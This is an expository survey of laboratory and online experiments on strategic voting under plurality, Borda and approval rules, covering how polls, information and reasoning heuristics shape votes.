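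One majority candidate was ahead of the other in 44 of the 48 plurality polls, and the one who was ahead won or tied for first place in all but three of those elections. In the other four polls the two were level. Blue won three of the elections that followed and tied for first in the fourth. Four cases are not many, but they suggest that when a poll shows the two majority candidates level, the majority does about as badly as it would under sincere voting.

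Some groups without polls had a harder time. In one, two supporters of the trailing majority candidate kept voting for him, so the other majority candidate could do no better than tie with Blue in election after election. In another, several Blue supporters realised that the outcome would not change unless they acted, and voted for the trailing majority candidate. This encouraged some of his real supporters to return to him, so the majority lost its lead. These Blue supporters had voted against their own interest in one election to improve their chances in the next. Repeated elections make such moves possible, so the results may not apply to a single election.

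### Thinking one step further

Polls predicted results poorly under approval voting and the Borda count. Blue led five approval polls but won none of those elections outright. He led nine Borda polls but won or tied only one of those elections.

Level-k reasoning, a model that classifies people by how many steps ahead they think, helps explain this. A level-0 person does not consider what others will do. A level-1 person chooses the best response to level-0 people, a level-2 person the best response to level-1 people, and so on.

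If level-0 voters rank the candidates sincerely under Borda and Blue's supporters divide their second places equally, Orange and Green get 15 points each and Blue gets 12. A level-1 Orange supporter sees Green as the rival to beat, so she buries him by ranking Blue second. If all eight majority voters bury their rival this way, Orange and Green fall to 11 points each and Blue wins with 20. A level-2 voter expects this and goes back to the sincere ranking.

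Approval voting produces a similar back-and-forth. If level-0 voters approve only their favourites, Blue leads by six to four, so level-1 majority voters approve both Orange and Green. Level-2 voters then expect Blue to have no chance and approve only their favourite again. Under plurality, further reasoning doesn't help the majority. Orange and Green have four votes each against Blue's six, and neither half of the majority has more reason than the other to switch, so voters at every level vote sincerely until some public signal distinguishes the two candidates.

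Participants responded to the last result in roughly this way. Majority voters approved both their candidates significantly more often when Blue had led the previous poll or election, and under Borda they buried significantly more often when he had trailed. Many also seem to have expected others to respond. Under Borda, Blue's supporters left more than two thirds of their poll forms blank, apparently to make him look weak. Among majority voters, 58 percent of Borda poll forms would have made no sense as election ballots, compared with 7 percent under plurality.

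A weakness of the model is that the researcher must decide what level-0 voters do. If the researcher assumes they approve both majority candidates instead of one, the model's predictions for the levels swap.

Some election ballots also made no sense, because the voter had a better option whatever she believed about the other votes. For majority voters, these ballots were blank, approved everyone, or contradicted their preferences with no possible benefit. They made up 1 to 3 percent of majority ballots under plurality, 2 to 3 percent under Borda and 7 to 13 percent under approval. Blue's supporters cast such ballots more often, 5 to 22 percent of the time, though some may have been trying to influence later elections.

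### What changes when voters know each other's preferences

Participants in the Iowa experiments knew how many voters had each set of preferences. In *The Problem of the Divided Majority*, Granic (2016) tested how much this knowledge matters by showing half of his 336 participants the full payoff table and the other half only their own payoffs. Everyone saw the results of past elections. He also added a fourth candidate, D, whom everyone ranked second. In each group of seven, two people ranked the candidates A, D, C, B, three ranked them B, D, C, A, and two ranked them C, D, A, B. B, the minority's candidate, is a Condorcet loser, and D is the Condorcet winner.

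Percentage of elections won:

| Method | D, preferences known | D, preferences unknown | B, preferences known | B, preferences unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 54 | 9 | 35 | 47 |
| Approval | 75 | 62 | 17 | 24 |
| Borda | 73 | 72 | 7 | 9 |

Under plurality, D's share of wins fell from 54 to 9 percent when voters did not know each other's preferences. Sincere voters give D no votes, so the results don't show that everyone would accept him. Approval and Borda ballots can record support for a second choice, and under those rules D looked strong from the first count.

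Knowing the payoff table made majority voters much more willing to abandon their favourites under plurality, even before they had many results to go on. In the first two elections of each series of eight, 44 percent of their votes were sincere when they knew the table and 89 percent when they did not. The groups without the table learned to defeat B, who seldom won by the end of each series, but they usually did so by uniting behind A or C. Past results helped them much more in choosing between candidates who already had votes than in finding one who had none. In the last election of the whole experiment, D won 38 percent of the time in these groups, compared with 75 percent in the groups that knew the table.

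Information made little difference under Borda, where people voted strategically with or without it. Fully sincere rankings made up 42 percent of ballots with the table and 47 percent without it. Voters buried a rival on 22 and 24 percent of ballots respectively, and put a less preferred candidate above their favourite on 25 and 19 percent. Of the 112 Borda participants, 60 ranked D last in some elections, typically when he was competing with their favourite, and first in others, typically when a worse candidate threatened to win.

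Granic's design makes coordination easier than it might be elsewhere, because D is the compromise candidate, the Condorcet winner, and the candidate who earns the group the most money. A real electorate with four candidates may have no such obvious choice.

### Votes with errors in them

In *Information and Strategic Voting*, Tyszler and Schram (2011) also varied what voters knew, but they used only plurality voting and included no candidate that two factions both ranked last. Before each of 40 elections, each of the 12 voters in a group drew one of three rankings at random: ABC, BCA or CAB. A voter earned 10 points if her first choice won and 1 if her last choice did. Her second choice was worth 3 points in half the groups and 8 in the others. Half the groups of each kind learned before each vote how many people held each ranking.

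The researchers' predictions came from quantal response equilibrium, a model in which people make mistakes but make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. If a voter expects to earn u(A), u(B) or u(C) by voting for each candidate, then

chance of voting for A = exp(u(A)/μ) ÷ [exp(u(A)/μ) + exp(u(B)/μ) + exp(u(C)/μ)],

where μ measures how error-prone she is. If μ is close to zero, she almost always chooses the best vote. If it is very large, she votes at random. Suppose μ is 0.5 and the three votes would earn her 6, 5.5 and 5 points on average. She then chooses them with chances of 67, 24 and 9 percent. If the values are 6, 5.95 and 5.9, the chances are 37, 33 and 30 percent, because a mistake now costs her almost nothing. What she expects to earn depends on how others vote, including their mistakes. In equilibrium, everyone's chances of voting each way are consistent with everyone else's.

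Tyszler and Schram estimated μ at 0.55 from a pilot experiment in Brazil, so they did not adjust the model to fit the main results. The table gives the percentage of votes for the voter's second choice, with the model's predictions in brackets. The researchers call these strategic votes, and they are compromises in the sense used here.

| Value of second choice | Preferences unknown | Preferences known |
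|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 5 (6) | 17 (16) |
| 8 points | 19 (31) | 25 (31) |

Information clearly increased compromising when the second choice was worth little, but the increase was not statistically significant when the second choice was worth 8 points. The value of the second choice affected compromising in both information conditions, which is some of the best evidence here on the strength of preferences. The Iowa experiments could not test this because everyone in the majority valued their second choice highly.

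The model also suggests that a vote for a second choice may be a mistake that only slightly lowers the voter's expected payoff, rather than a strategic calculation. When preferences are unknown, voters who made no mistakes would all vote sincerely in the model's equilibrium. The 6 and 31 percent it predicts come entirely from mistakes and from voters allowing for other people's mistakes. Voting for the second choice by mistake reduces the expected payoff less when that choice is worth 8. The formula does not carry over to national elections. With a million voters, one vote so rarely affects the result that the model predicts nearly random voting, and Tyszler and Schram do not propose it for that purpose.

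When voters knew the distribution of preferences, supporters of the candidate with the fewest first choices compromised more than half the time, while supporters of the leading candidate almost never did. The leading candidate won at least 93 percent of these elections, compared with 72 to 88 percent when voters did not know the distribution. Tyszler and Schram describe this as correctly aggregating preferences, but that depends on judging by first choices. If five voters rank A, B, C, four rank B, C, A and three rank C, A, B, then A leads on first choices, yet seven of the twelve prefer C to A.

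In a follow-up, *Strategic Voting in Heterogeneous Electorates*, Tyszler and Schram (2013) mixed people with strong and weak second choices in the same group, and strategic voting seemed to become less common. Learning how many people held each ranking still affected how participants voted, but learning how strongly those people held it made no significant further difference.

### When the majority doesn't know which candidate is better

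A majority can also be divided because its members have different information. Bouton, Castanheira and Llorente-Saguer (2013), in *Divided Majority and Information Aggregation*, studied this with groups of 12 participants in Bonn. Before each election, a computer secretly chose either a red jar, with six red balls and three blue, or a blue jar, with six blue and three red. Each participant saw one ball from the chosen jar and then voted for red, blue or gray. Everyone earned 2 euros if the winning colour matched the jar, 1.10 euros if red or blue won but didn't match it, and 20 cents if gray won. The computer cast either seven or nine votes for gray.

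Under plurality, the twelve voters can combine what they know if each votes for the colour of her ball, but this splits their votes and can let gray win. With seven votes for gray, the right colour wins 73 percent of the time and gray 23 percent. With nine, gray wins 71 percent of the time. If all twelve always vote blue instead, gray cannot win, but blue is the right colour only half the time.

Approval voting lets the majority defeat gray and still use what its members saw. Suppose three participants always approve both red and blue, while the other nine approve only the colour they saw. One colour must get at least five of the nine single approvals, and the three double approvals raise its total to at least eight, which beats gray's seven. The double approvals add equally to red and blue, so the winner is the colour that most of the nine saw, and it is the right one 85.5 percent of the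 time. Against nine gray votes, the group needs seven double approvals and five single ones. The winning colour then has at least ten votes and is right 79 percent of the time. The group needs both kinds of ballot. If all twelve approved both colours, gray would lose, but red and blue would tie whatever balls the participants had seen.

Under plurality with the smaller minority, about 91 percent of votes matched the voter's ball throughout the 100 elections. With the larger minority, almost everyone began by voting to match their ball, but all six groups ended up voting mostly for a single colour. In most groups it was the first colour to get more than six votes. The six groups took between 21 and 83 elections before that colour regularly had enough votes to win, far longer than most voting experiments last.

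In the second half of the experiment, participants using approval voting approved both colours 24 percent of the time with the smaller minority and 52 percent with the larger, compared with the 25 and 58 percent that the division of labour just described would require. Many also specialised without being assigned these roles, some always approving both colours and others always approving one. Over the same elections, approval voters earned more than plurality voters, 1.84 euros to 1.39 with the smaller minority and 1.69 to 1.48 with the larger.

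Approval voters also made fewer mistakes than plurality voters, whereas in Iowa approval voting had produced the most pointless ballots among majority voters. The two findings are hard to compare because, with the larger minority, Bouton and colleagues counted a plurality vote as a mistake if it differed from the colour the group eventually settled on. Votes cast while a group was still coordinating could therefore count as mistakes.

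In another version, eight of the nine balls in the blue jar were blue. A red ball was then stronger evidence than a blue one, and in theory people who saw blue should vote red about 8.5 percent of the time to correct the imbalance. In the five groups that did not settle on blue, they did so 8.4 percent of the time. This close match is weak evidence on its own, because in the original version with the smaller minority, people voted against their ball 8.9 percent of the time with no reason to. Better evidence is that people who saw red voted blue less than 2 percent of the time, so the deviations were mainly in the direction the theory predicts.

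In the experiments described here, shared signals helped a divided majority to coordinate, whether the signal was a poll, a past result or just the order of names. But these signals were unusually reliable. Participants could try to mislead each other in the Iowa polls, but the announced totals were exact and everyone saw the same ones. Meffert and colleagues (2011) object that it is hard to generalise from such abstract experiments, which use money in place of political preferences. They instead ran an experiment during two German state election campaigns, in which they varied the polls and the signals about possible coalitions that participants saw.

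## One voter facing a poll

A voter in a large election has a simpler problem than one in a group of a dozen, where each person has to guess what the others will do while they are guessing about her. In a large election, nobody else will react to her ballot, and a poll is often all she has to go on. Tal, Meir and Gal (2015), in *A Study of Human Behavior in Online Voting*, reproduced this situation by giving each participant a computer-simulated electorate.

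The participants were Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay, and they had to pass a quiz on the rules. In each round a participant saw three candidates and what she would earn if each one won: 10 cents for her first choice, 5 for her second and nothing for her last. She then saw a poll of 103, 1,009 or 10,007 voters and cast one plurality vote. The computer drew all the other votes at random in the proportions of the poll, so if 46 of 103 people backed Grey, each simulated voter had a 46 in 103 chance of voting for Grey. Participants knew only that the poll was inexact, though they saw the result after each round. They could play up to 20 rounds, with new preferences and a new poll each time. The 134 participants cast 2,379 votes.

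### Drawn to the leader

Tal and colleagues expected that no participants would vote for their last choice, since doing so can never raise their earnings. About 5 percent of votes went that way. The researchers traced most of these to a few people who seemed to click almost at random, and set aside anyone who voted for their last choice in at least a fifth of their rounds. A second group always voted for their first choice. Most participants were in neither group, and their votes depended on the poll. In rounds with 1,009 voters, they voted for their first choice 92 percent of the time when that candidate led the poll and 70 percent of the time when that candidate was second. When their first choice was last, they usually voted for their second choice, doing so 73 percent of the time if that candidate led the poll and 64 percent if that candidate was the runner-up.

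The 70 percent is odd. If a voter's favourite is in second place, the most likely tie involves him, so voting for anyone else lowers her expected earnings. Many people still voted for someone else, mostly the leader.

A larger set of data from the same kind of game shows this more clearly. Fairstein, Lauz and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Strategic Voting Behavior with Poll Information*, analysed the votes of 595 participants. They put 10 to 15 percent of them in the group that always votes sincerely. About 40 percent often compromised when their favourite was last and otherwise voted sincerely, and about half both compromised and leaned towards the poll leader. The later journal article on these experiments, *Strategic voting in the lab* (2020), also found that the largest group did both. The 2018 paper includes counts of the votes cast, which work out to these percentages:

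| Order of candidates in the poll | Voted for first choice | Voted for second choice | Voted for last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second choice, first choice, last choice | 55 | 44 | 1 |
| Last choice, first choice, second choice | 76 | 9 | 15 |
| Second choice, last choice, first choice | 33 | 65 | 2 |
| Last choice, second choice, first choice | 36 | 45 | 19 |

People voted for their last choice 15 to 19 percent of the time when that candidate led the poll, and 1 or 2 percent of the time otherwise. Random clicking would not produce that difference, so at least some of the people Tal and colleagues set aside as random may have been following the leader. This also makes the 65 percent in the third row harder to interpret, because a vote for a second choice who leads the poll may be a compromise or just a vote for whoever is ahead.

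Compromising is not always the strategic vote when the voter's favourite is last in the poll. With payments of 10, 5 and 0, voting for the second choice is better under the calculus of voting only if a tie between the second and last choices is more than twice as likely as the other two ties combined. In an example from Tal and colleagues, the candidates have 46, 31 and 26 votes in the poll, and the chance of a tie for first is about 0.9 percent between the top two and 0.15 percent between the first and the third. A supporter of the third candidate should compromise. But in their closest polls of 103 people, only a vote or two separated the candidates, so all three ties were about equally likely and the voter did better to stay with her favourite. With 10,007 voters, the same percentage gaps amount to dozens of votes or more, and compromising is better under the formula even in the closest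 polls.

The participants' behaviour slightly reflected what the formula would recommend. In the electorate of 103, they compromised significantly more when their favourite was further behind, but with 10,007 voters the effect practically disappeared. Tal and colleagues call the pattern preliminary, and it was much weaker than the effect of the order of the candidates. Still, it is slight evidence against the view that people looked only at who was first, second and third.

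### Three rules applied to one poll

In 2019, Fairstein and colleagues asked which rule best predicts how a particular person will vote. They collected more than 14,000 new decisions from 520 people, who each played up to 36 rounds with polls of 1,000 voters. They combined these with the earlier online data and data from Tyszler and Schram's twelve-person elections.

Different rules can lead the same voter to very different choices. The voter in the first section's example values five candidates at 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0, and sees a poll that gives them 25, 70, 20, 100 and 80 votes. If she picks the candidate she prefers from the top two in the poll, she votes for her fourth choice. If she picks from the top four, she votes for her first. Under the calculus of voting, her choice depends on how many voters she imagines, and the researchers adjust that number to fit each person.

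*Local dominance*, a rule that Reshef Meir and two colleagues proposed in 2014, does without probabilities. The voter supposes only that each candidate's score may differ from the poll by up to some fraction r of the n people in it. The leader could then lose r × n votes and a rival could gain as many, so a candidate is a possible winner if

his votes in the poll ≥ the leader's votes − 2 × r × n.

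If at least two candidates are possible winners, the voter rules out everyone else and the possible winner she likes least, then votes for the one she likes best among those who remain. If there is only one possible winner, she thinks her vote cannot matter and votes for her favourite of all the candidates.

In the example, n is 295. When r is 0.01, a candidate needs 100 − 5.9, or about 94, votes to be a possible winner. Only the voter's fourth choice has enough, so she votes for her first choice. When r is 0.08, the threshold falls to about 53 votes, and her second, fourth and last choices are all possible winners. She rules out her last choice and votes for her second.

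Between these two settings, a voter who thinks the scores may be out by 10 to 14 votes sees a race between her fourth and last choices, and votes for her fourth. If she thinks they may be out by 15 votes, her second choice is also in the race, and at 38 votes her first choice is too. As her trust in the poll declines, she therefore votes for her first choice, then her fourth, then her second, then her first again. This means that someone who always votes sincerely may trust the polls completely or hardly at all.

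The rule also treats every score inside the margin as possible and every score outside it as impossible. *An Enriched Model of Strategic Voting under Uncertainty* (Surugue and Destercke, 2026) replaces the single margin with several nested ones, so that a voter can give half her trust to scores very near the poll, some to a wider band and the rest to an even wider one. This generalisation is theoretical, and the 2019 tests use the original rule.

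Under local dominance, voters never follow a leader who is certain to win. Fairstein and colleagues therefore tested a second version, in which a voter who sees only one possible winner votes for him. In this version, with r at 0.01, the voter in the example would vote for her fourth choice instead of her first.

Their own proposal, the *attainability-utility* rule, gives each candidate a single score and picks the highest. Attainability measures how well a candidate stands in the poll. If s(c) is candidate c's share of the poll and m the number of candidates, then

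A(c) = ½ + arctan(β × (s(c) − 1/m)) ÷ π.

A candidate with exactly an average share gets ½, and the number rises towards 1 or falls towards 0 as his share moves away from the average. A voter with a high β treats small leads as important. The score combines attainability with the candidate's value to her, u(c):

score of c = (u(c) + ε)^α × A(c)^(2−α).

The small constant ε keeps a candidate worth nothing from automatically scoring zero. The exponent α, between 0 and 2, sets how much she cares about value compared with popularity. At 0 she always votes for the leader, and at 2 she always votes for her favourite. At 1 the two count equally and the score is roughly value times attainability. With β at 5, the example comes out like this:

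| Candidate | Value | Votes in poll | Attainability | Value × attainability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | 40 | 25 | 0.33 | 13.3 |
| Second choice | 30 | 70 | 0.56 | 16.8 |
| Third choice | 20 | 20 | 0.31 | 6.3 |
| Fourth choice | 10 | 100 | 0.69 | 6.9 |
| Last choice | 0 | 80 | 0.61 | 0 |

She votes for her second choice. She would vote for her first if α were above about 1.3, and for her fourth if it were below about 0.3. She never votes for her third choice, because her second is both worth more to her and ahead of it in the poll. Fairstein and colleagues call a candidate like her third choice dominated. Her last choice is also dominated, by her fourth.

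The attainabilities are a rough impression of each candidate's standing, formed without considering which two candidates might tie. They cannot be the candidates' chances of winning, because they add up to about 2.5 rather than 1.

### Predicting votes the rules had not seen

Most of the experiments in earlier sections compared a theory with votes after the fact. A flexible enough rule can fit almost any set of past votes, so Fairstein and colleagues tested how well each rule predicted votes that had not been used to fit it. They split each person's votes into ten parts, chose the parameters that best fitted nine of them, and used those parameters to predict the tenth. They repeated this until they had predicted every part.

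The attainability-utility rule made fewer errors than the other voting rules in all four data sets, and the difference was statistically significant in three. In Tyszler and Schram's elections it did not clearly beat a simpler version with α fixed at 1, perhaps because most voters there had a favourite with enough support that every rule predicted the same vote. Local dominance with the leader added came second overall. The calculus of voting and plain local dominance made far more errors.

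For comparison, the researchers trained a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. It could learn from hundreds of other participants, while the voting rules used only the person's own votes. But the attainability-utility rule was almost as accurate overall, and it was more accurate for about 100 of the 335 people in the largest new data set. The random forest's error rose sharply when it was trained on only one person's votes.

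The rule's accuracy depended heavily on the poll. When the voter's favourite led, the rule was wrong 5 to 11 percent of the time, though any rule that predicts a sincere vote is usually right in that case. When the favourite was second, it was wrong 20 to 34 percent of the time. The hardest polls reversed the voter's preferences, with her last choice leading and her favourite third, and there the rule was wrong 36 to 47 percent of the time. In the 2018 data, always guessing the second choice in that situation would have been wrong 55 percent of the time. The rule does better than that, but it still mispredicts many votes in the case where strategic voting matters most.

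Some people were also much harder to predict than others. The rule's error was below 18 percent for participants who never chose a dominated candidate and almost 50 percent for those who did so more than twice. Each dominated vote counts as an error because none of the rules can predict it, but each additional dominated vote was associated with about 1.6 to 3 errors, including itself. The researchers conclude that dominated votes are a sign of randomness in a person's other votes too.

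Across the two new data sets, the attainability-utility rule was the best predictor for 129 participants, and the simple rule of choosing the best of the top one, two or three was the best for 120, so it would be too strong to say that most people use the attainability-utility rule. That rule has two parameters to fit, and its error fell faster as people played more rounds, so Fairstein and colleagues suspect that it sometimes went wrong for lack of data. But the participants may instead differ from one another, and the researchers say it would take richer data to settle the question.

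The calculus of voting never recommends a voter's last choice, or the leader when her favourite is second, so it was bound to miss nearly every vote that people cast because a candidate was ahead. Much of the gap between it and the winning attainability-utility rule may therefore come from leader bias, and may be weak evidence of whether people think about ties. Local dominance with leader bias is a fairer rival because it allows for both leader bias and thinking about ties. The attainability-utility rule beat it too, but by less. Replacing attainability with each candidate's true probability of winning did not improve the predictions.

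People's accounts of how they voted matched their actual votes only loosely. Some described a strategy close to one of the rules. One participant reported usually backing the leader, but choosing whoever paid most if the candidates were close. But a different rule often predicted these people's votes better than the one they had described, and some who said they would never vote for their last choice did so. In the larger new data set, 63 percent of those who answered said they had kept to one strategy and 18 percent said they had changed. The attainability-utility rule was wrong 30 percent of the time for those who said they had changed, compared with 24 percent for those who said they had not.

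### Votes that cost nothing

The votes in these experiments were worth fractions of a cent. In the poll of 46, 31 and 26, a supporter of the third candidate who compromises instead of voting sincerely raises her expected earnings by less than a twentieth of a cent. Tal and colleagues defend the low stakes as realistic, since a vote in a national election hardly ever matters either. But the low stakes also gave participants almost no way to learn from their earnings, and their voting in the last ten rounds did not differ significantly from that in the first ten. The classroom groups, by contrast, saw their votes change the winner over repeated elections.

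A voter loses nothing by following a leader who is sure to win, so the participant who did so "except when it was a close race" was behaving sensibly. There is some evidence that people rely on the poll less when their vote is more likely to affect the result. In the 2018 data, the fitted values of α were much higher in electorates of fewer than ten, where each participant had a real chance of deciding the result, meaning that participants there gave more weight to what the candidates were worth to them.

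Low stakes do not explain why people chose the leader, though. A voter whose vote makes no difference could just as easily support her favourite, and would if she enjoyed expressing a preference. The payments were fixed and on the screen, which rules out a common explanation of herding in political science, that uncertain voters treat a candidate's popularity as a sign of his quality. Tal and colleagues suggest that voting for the leader is a second default, which takes as little effort as voting for one's favourite. In a small test with 25 participants whose rewards the researchers varied, people still sometimes voted for a last choice whose victory would have cost them money.

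Other experiments also find people responding to a lead in ways the calculus of voting does not predict. Agranov, Goeree and colleagues (2017), in *What Makes Voters Turn Out*, made voting costly, so people should have voted mainly when they expected a close result. Instead, they voted more often the further ahead they expected their own side to be. Boukouras, Jennings and colleagues (2022), in *Can Biased Polls Distort Electoral Results?*, showed some of their 375 participants only polls in which one particular candidate was ahead. That candidate won more often than with unbiased polls, even after eighteen elections. Boukouras and colleagues attribute this to distorted expectations about the vote, so ordinary compromising could explain the result as well as a liking for leaders could.

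An insincere vote is poor evidence of strategy. *Polls, coalition signals and strategic voting* reports an experiment that Meffert and colleagues ran during two German state campaigns. Only a small number of voters behaved as the theory of strategic voting predicts, and other factors explained most of the insincere votes.

Tal and colleagues also ran a second game in which participants saw one another's current votes, so they didn't have to imagine a tie to see that their own vote mattered. Groups of three, five or seven people voted among three candidates and took turns changing their votes until everyone stopped or time ran out. When participants could immediately get a better result by switching, they did so about 60 percent of the time. When no switch would help, they kept their vote more than 90 percent of the time. At least three quarters of the games settled, nearly always at a point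 where nobody could gain by switching alone.

### Imagining that the vote matters

A voter who sees only a poll has to imagine a tie that has probably not happened and decide what she would want if it had. In *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction*, Esponda and Vespa (2012) tested experimentally whether this step is what people find difficult. Their task had only two options, and the difficulty was working out which was right.

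A jar holds ten balls, say seven red and three blue, and a computer draws one. The participant votes for red or blue without seeing it. Two computerised voters do see it, and she knows the rule they follow. If the ball is red, both vote red. If it is blue, each votes blue with some probability, say one half. She earns $2 if the majority of the three votes matches the ball.

She should always vote blue, even though seven of the ten balls are red. Her vote matters only when the two computers disagree, because otherwise they already form a majority. They can disagree only if the ball is blue. She can work this out without calculating any probabilities. In this example, a blue vote gives the right majority 92.5 percent of the time and a red vote 77.5 percent.

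After 40 rounds with varying jars and probabilities, 19 percent of the New York University students who received no feedback were consistently voting the right way, compared with 47 percent of those who saw the result of every round. Many of the rest voted for the more common colour in the jar. Others voted for the colour that the computers were more likely to choose, which resembles following the leader of a poll, though Esponda and Vespa think this habit may be specific to their task.

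They then let a new group see the computers' votes before voting. When the computers disagreed, roughly three quarters of these participants correctly voted blue, so most could draw the right conclusion from a disagreement they could see. But when the same people had to advise someone who would vote without seeing the computers' votes, only 21 percent gave the right advice in all three cases they considered, even after 93 rounds of experience.

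Hints barely helped participants vote correctly. One question asked participants in the original version to suppose the ball was red and say whether their vote could change the majority. Of 76 people who had not yet found the right strategy, 62 answered correctly, but only five of those 62 started voting accordingly. A full written explanation helped more, raising the share who voted correctly from 28 to 57 percent among those who received no feedback. In a further test, described in the online appendix to the published article (2014), 59 people faced the jar and computers of the example above in every round and saw the full history of results. Only 49 percent were voting correctly after 40 rounds, so the variety of jars did not explain the mistakes.

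Low stakes probably don't explain this. Some participants who could see the computers' votes had to recommend what a partner should do if the computers disagreed. The recommendation counted only if the computers later disagreed, yet about 80 percent of these participants learned to give the right one.

This bears only indirectly on polls, because Esponda and Vespa's participants had to infer a fact from a tie, while a plurality voter already knows which candidate she prefers and has to judge which ties are likely. But both must reason from a tie that may never happen, and a voter following the calculus of voting must do so once for every pair of candidates, or ten times with five candidates. Fairstein and colleagues explain the success of their rule in a similar way. Drawing on the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, they suggest that people replace a hard question about probabilities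 with the easier one of how strong each candidate looks in the poll. They expect the advantage of judging candidates one at a time to grow with the number of candidates, but they could not test this because their experiments had only three.

Ward's dissertation, *Essays in Experimental Economics*, tested several versions of a jury vote. Many participants behaved as if they had considered when their vote would matter, but in one version they largely failed to, perhaps because the other voters' strategies were counterintuitive. *Contingent Belief Updating* (Aina, Amelio and Brütt, 2023) studies the same kind of reasoning without an election. It compares what people conclude from news they have received with what they say they would conclude if they received it. A later version of the paper reports that people treat imagined news as less informative than real news.

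## Approval ballots in the laboratory

A voter's order of preference doesn't determine how many candidates she should approve. Even an experimenter who has set a participant's preferences therefore cannot use them to predict her approval ballot, as Alós-Ferrer, Garagnani and García-Segarra (2025) point out in *The framing of elections*.

Scheuerman and colleagues studied how many candidates people approve. They recruited 104 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk. In each election, a participant saw five candidates, most worth between 0 and 25 cents to her, and the number of approvals each already had. She then cast her ballot and saw who won. Each election had one, two or three winners, and she earned the sum of their values. Sometimes her ballot was the last, and sometimes one or three more were still to come. Participants received $1 plus a bonus of up to $8 that depended on the results.

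### What one more approval is worth

In Scenario A, the leader has four approvals and is worth nothing. The other candidates have three approvals each and are worth 25, 10, 5 and 1 cents. Suppose there is one winner, no ballots are missing, and a random draw settles ties.

If the participant approves only the 25-cent candidate, that candidate ties with the leader, who is worth nothing to her, and she earns 12.5 cents on average. If she also approves the 10-cent candidate, three candidates tie and her average falls to (25 + 10 + 0) ÷ 3, or 11.7 cents. Adding a candidate to a tie raises her average only if he is worth more than the current average, and 10 is less than 12.5.

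The same vote counts give these average earnings, in cents, for each number of winners:

| Candidates approved | One winner | Two winners | Three winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25-cent candidate only | 12.5 | 25.0 | 30.3 |
| Best two | 11.7 | 23.3 | 35.0 |
| Best three | 10.0 | 20.0 | 30.0 |
| All four of value | 8.2 | 16.4 | 24.6 |

She should approve one candidate when there are one or two winners and two when there are three. (The article puts the best possible earnings with two and three winners at 22 and 31 cents, which does not fit its own vote counts, but it recommends the same ballots.)

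All four ballots in the table are sincere, so a participant who wants to vote honestly still has to choose among them. When there is one winner, the best ballot earns her 50% more than the worst. The leader rule recommends the worst ballot because she prefers all four candidates to the leader. But that rule is meant for large electorates, and in Scenario A a single ballot can create a five-way tie.

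### Most people approve their best few

On about 78 percent of the ballots in Scenario A, participants approved some number of their top candidates and nobody else. Scheuerman and colleagues call this "take the X best", a strategy in which the voter approves the X candidates they value most without considering how many approvals each candidate has.

The heuristic has no rule for how many candidates to approve, so it predicts that a ballot will be sincere but not which sincere ballot a voter will cast. It still captures part of how people vote. There are 32 ways to fill in an approval ballot with five candidates, and only four of them approve the voter's top one, two, three or four, so someone ticking boxes at random would cast such a ballot about one time in eight.

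Participants were much worse at deciding where to stop approving candidates. Only 24.7 percent of votes matched the optimal ballot with one winner, 19.7 percent with two and 14.2 percent with three. A longer report on the same participants, *Heuristic Strategies in Uncertain Approval Voting Environments* (Scheuerman, Mattei and colleagues, 2020), shows that they usually approved too many. Its figures combine Scenario A with a close variant, Scenario B, in which the leader is worth 1 cent. With one winner, 58 percent of ballots approved two or three candidates. With three winners, 62 percent approved three, when two would have been better.

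Participants found the best ballot least often when there were three winners, even though a mistake could cost them more then. In Scenario A, approving one candidate too many costs 5 cents with three winners and less than a cent with one. Low stakes might therefore explain only some of the mistakes.

Complete ballots, which approve every candidate of value to the voter, were rare in both scenarios. In single-winner elections, they made up 15.4 percent of participants' ballots in Scenario A and 14.7 percent in Scenario B, although casting one loses the voter far more money in Scenario B. There, a participant who votes last and casts a complete ballot gives the 1-cent candidate, who is leading, a fifth approval. This makes him the sole winner, so she earns 1 cent instead of the average of 13 cents she could have earned by approving only her favourite. If many people had been working out the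 consequences, the share of complete ballots should have fallen further in Scenario B. More likely, most participants left out the 1-cent candidate in both scenarios because he was worth so little.

An earlier study by the same team found similar behaviour without real money. In *Heuristics in Multi-Winner Approval Voting*, Scheuerman, Harman and colleagues (2019) asked 129 students to vote in four elections with imaginary payments. The students knew that they were casting the last ballot. About 12 percent of ballots were complete and 24 percent were optimal. The students approved 1.75 candidates on average when there were two winners and 2.17 when there were three.

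Few of these students stuck to one method. Five cast the optimal ballot in every election that had one, nine always approved their few favorite candidates, and nobody always cast a complete ballot. In an election where two worthless candidates were far ahead, 13 students approved only those two, much like the plurality voters who voted for the leader in a poll.

### A threshold for each candidate

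Scheuerman and colleagues found that existing models predicted the votes of their 104 participants poorly, and proposed a threshold rule. Under this rule, a voter approves every candidate whose mix of value and chance of winning is high enough. It resembles the attainability-utility rule for plurality voting, in which the voter picks only one candidate.

In Scenario A, the four valuable candidates have the same number of approvals, so they look equally likely to win and differ only in value. A voter with a high threshold approves only the 25-cent candidate, while voters with lower thresholds add the 10-cent candidate and then the 5-cent one. The rule produces the "best few" pattern and explains why voters stop at different points. It also depends on the number of winners, which helps explain why people approved more candidates when there were more places to fill.

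The threshold rule predicted between 58 and 68 percent of votes, far more than the optimal ballot did. Some of that advantage comes from fitting the rule to people's votes, whereas the optimal ballot has nothing to fit. The figures are lower than the leader rule's 87 percent in the classroom experiment of Van der Straeten and colleagues, but that percentage counts each decision about a candidate separately. A rule that gets 87 percent of separate decisions right, with independent errors, predicts all five marks on a ballot correctly only about half the time.

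### Missing ballots and extra winners

Participants in Scenarios A and B voted in much the same way whether none, one or three ballots were missing. With two winners, the best ballot changes from one approval to two once a ballot is missing, so participants should have responded. But ignoring the change reduced their earnings very little. If the missing voter is equally likely to approve or reject each candidate, the second approval raises a participant's average earnings in Scenario A from about 21.7 cents to 21.9, a difference too small to expect anyone to notice.

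Participants did notice when missing ballots gave them a chance to improve the result. In another scenario, two worthless candidates had four approvals each and the three valuable candidates had one each. When no ballots were missing, nothing a participant did could help, and 22.7 percent approved nobody. When three were missing, only 2.6 percent approved nobody.

The number of winners had a clearer effect. In Scenarios A and B, people voted significantly differently with three winners than with one or two. The comparison between two and three winners is more reliable because the researchers randomly assigned participants to one or the other. Single-winner elections always came first, so differences between those and the multi-winner elections may partly reflect practice.

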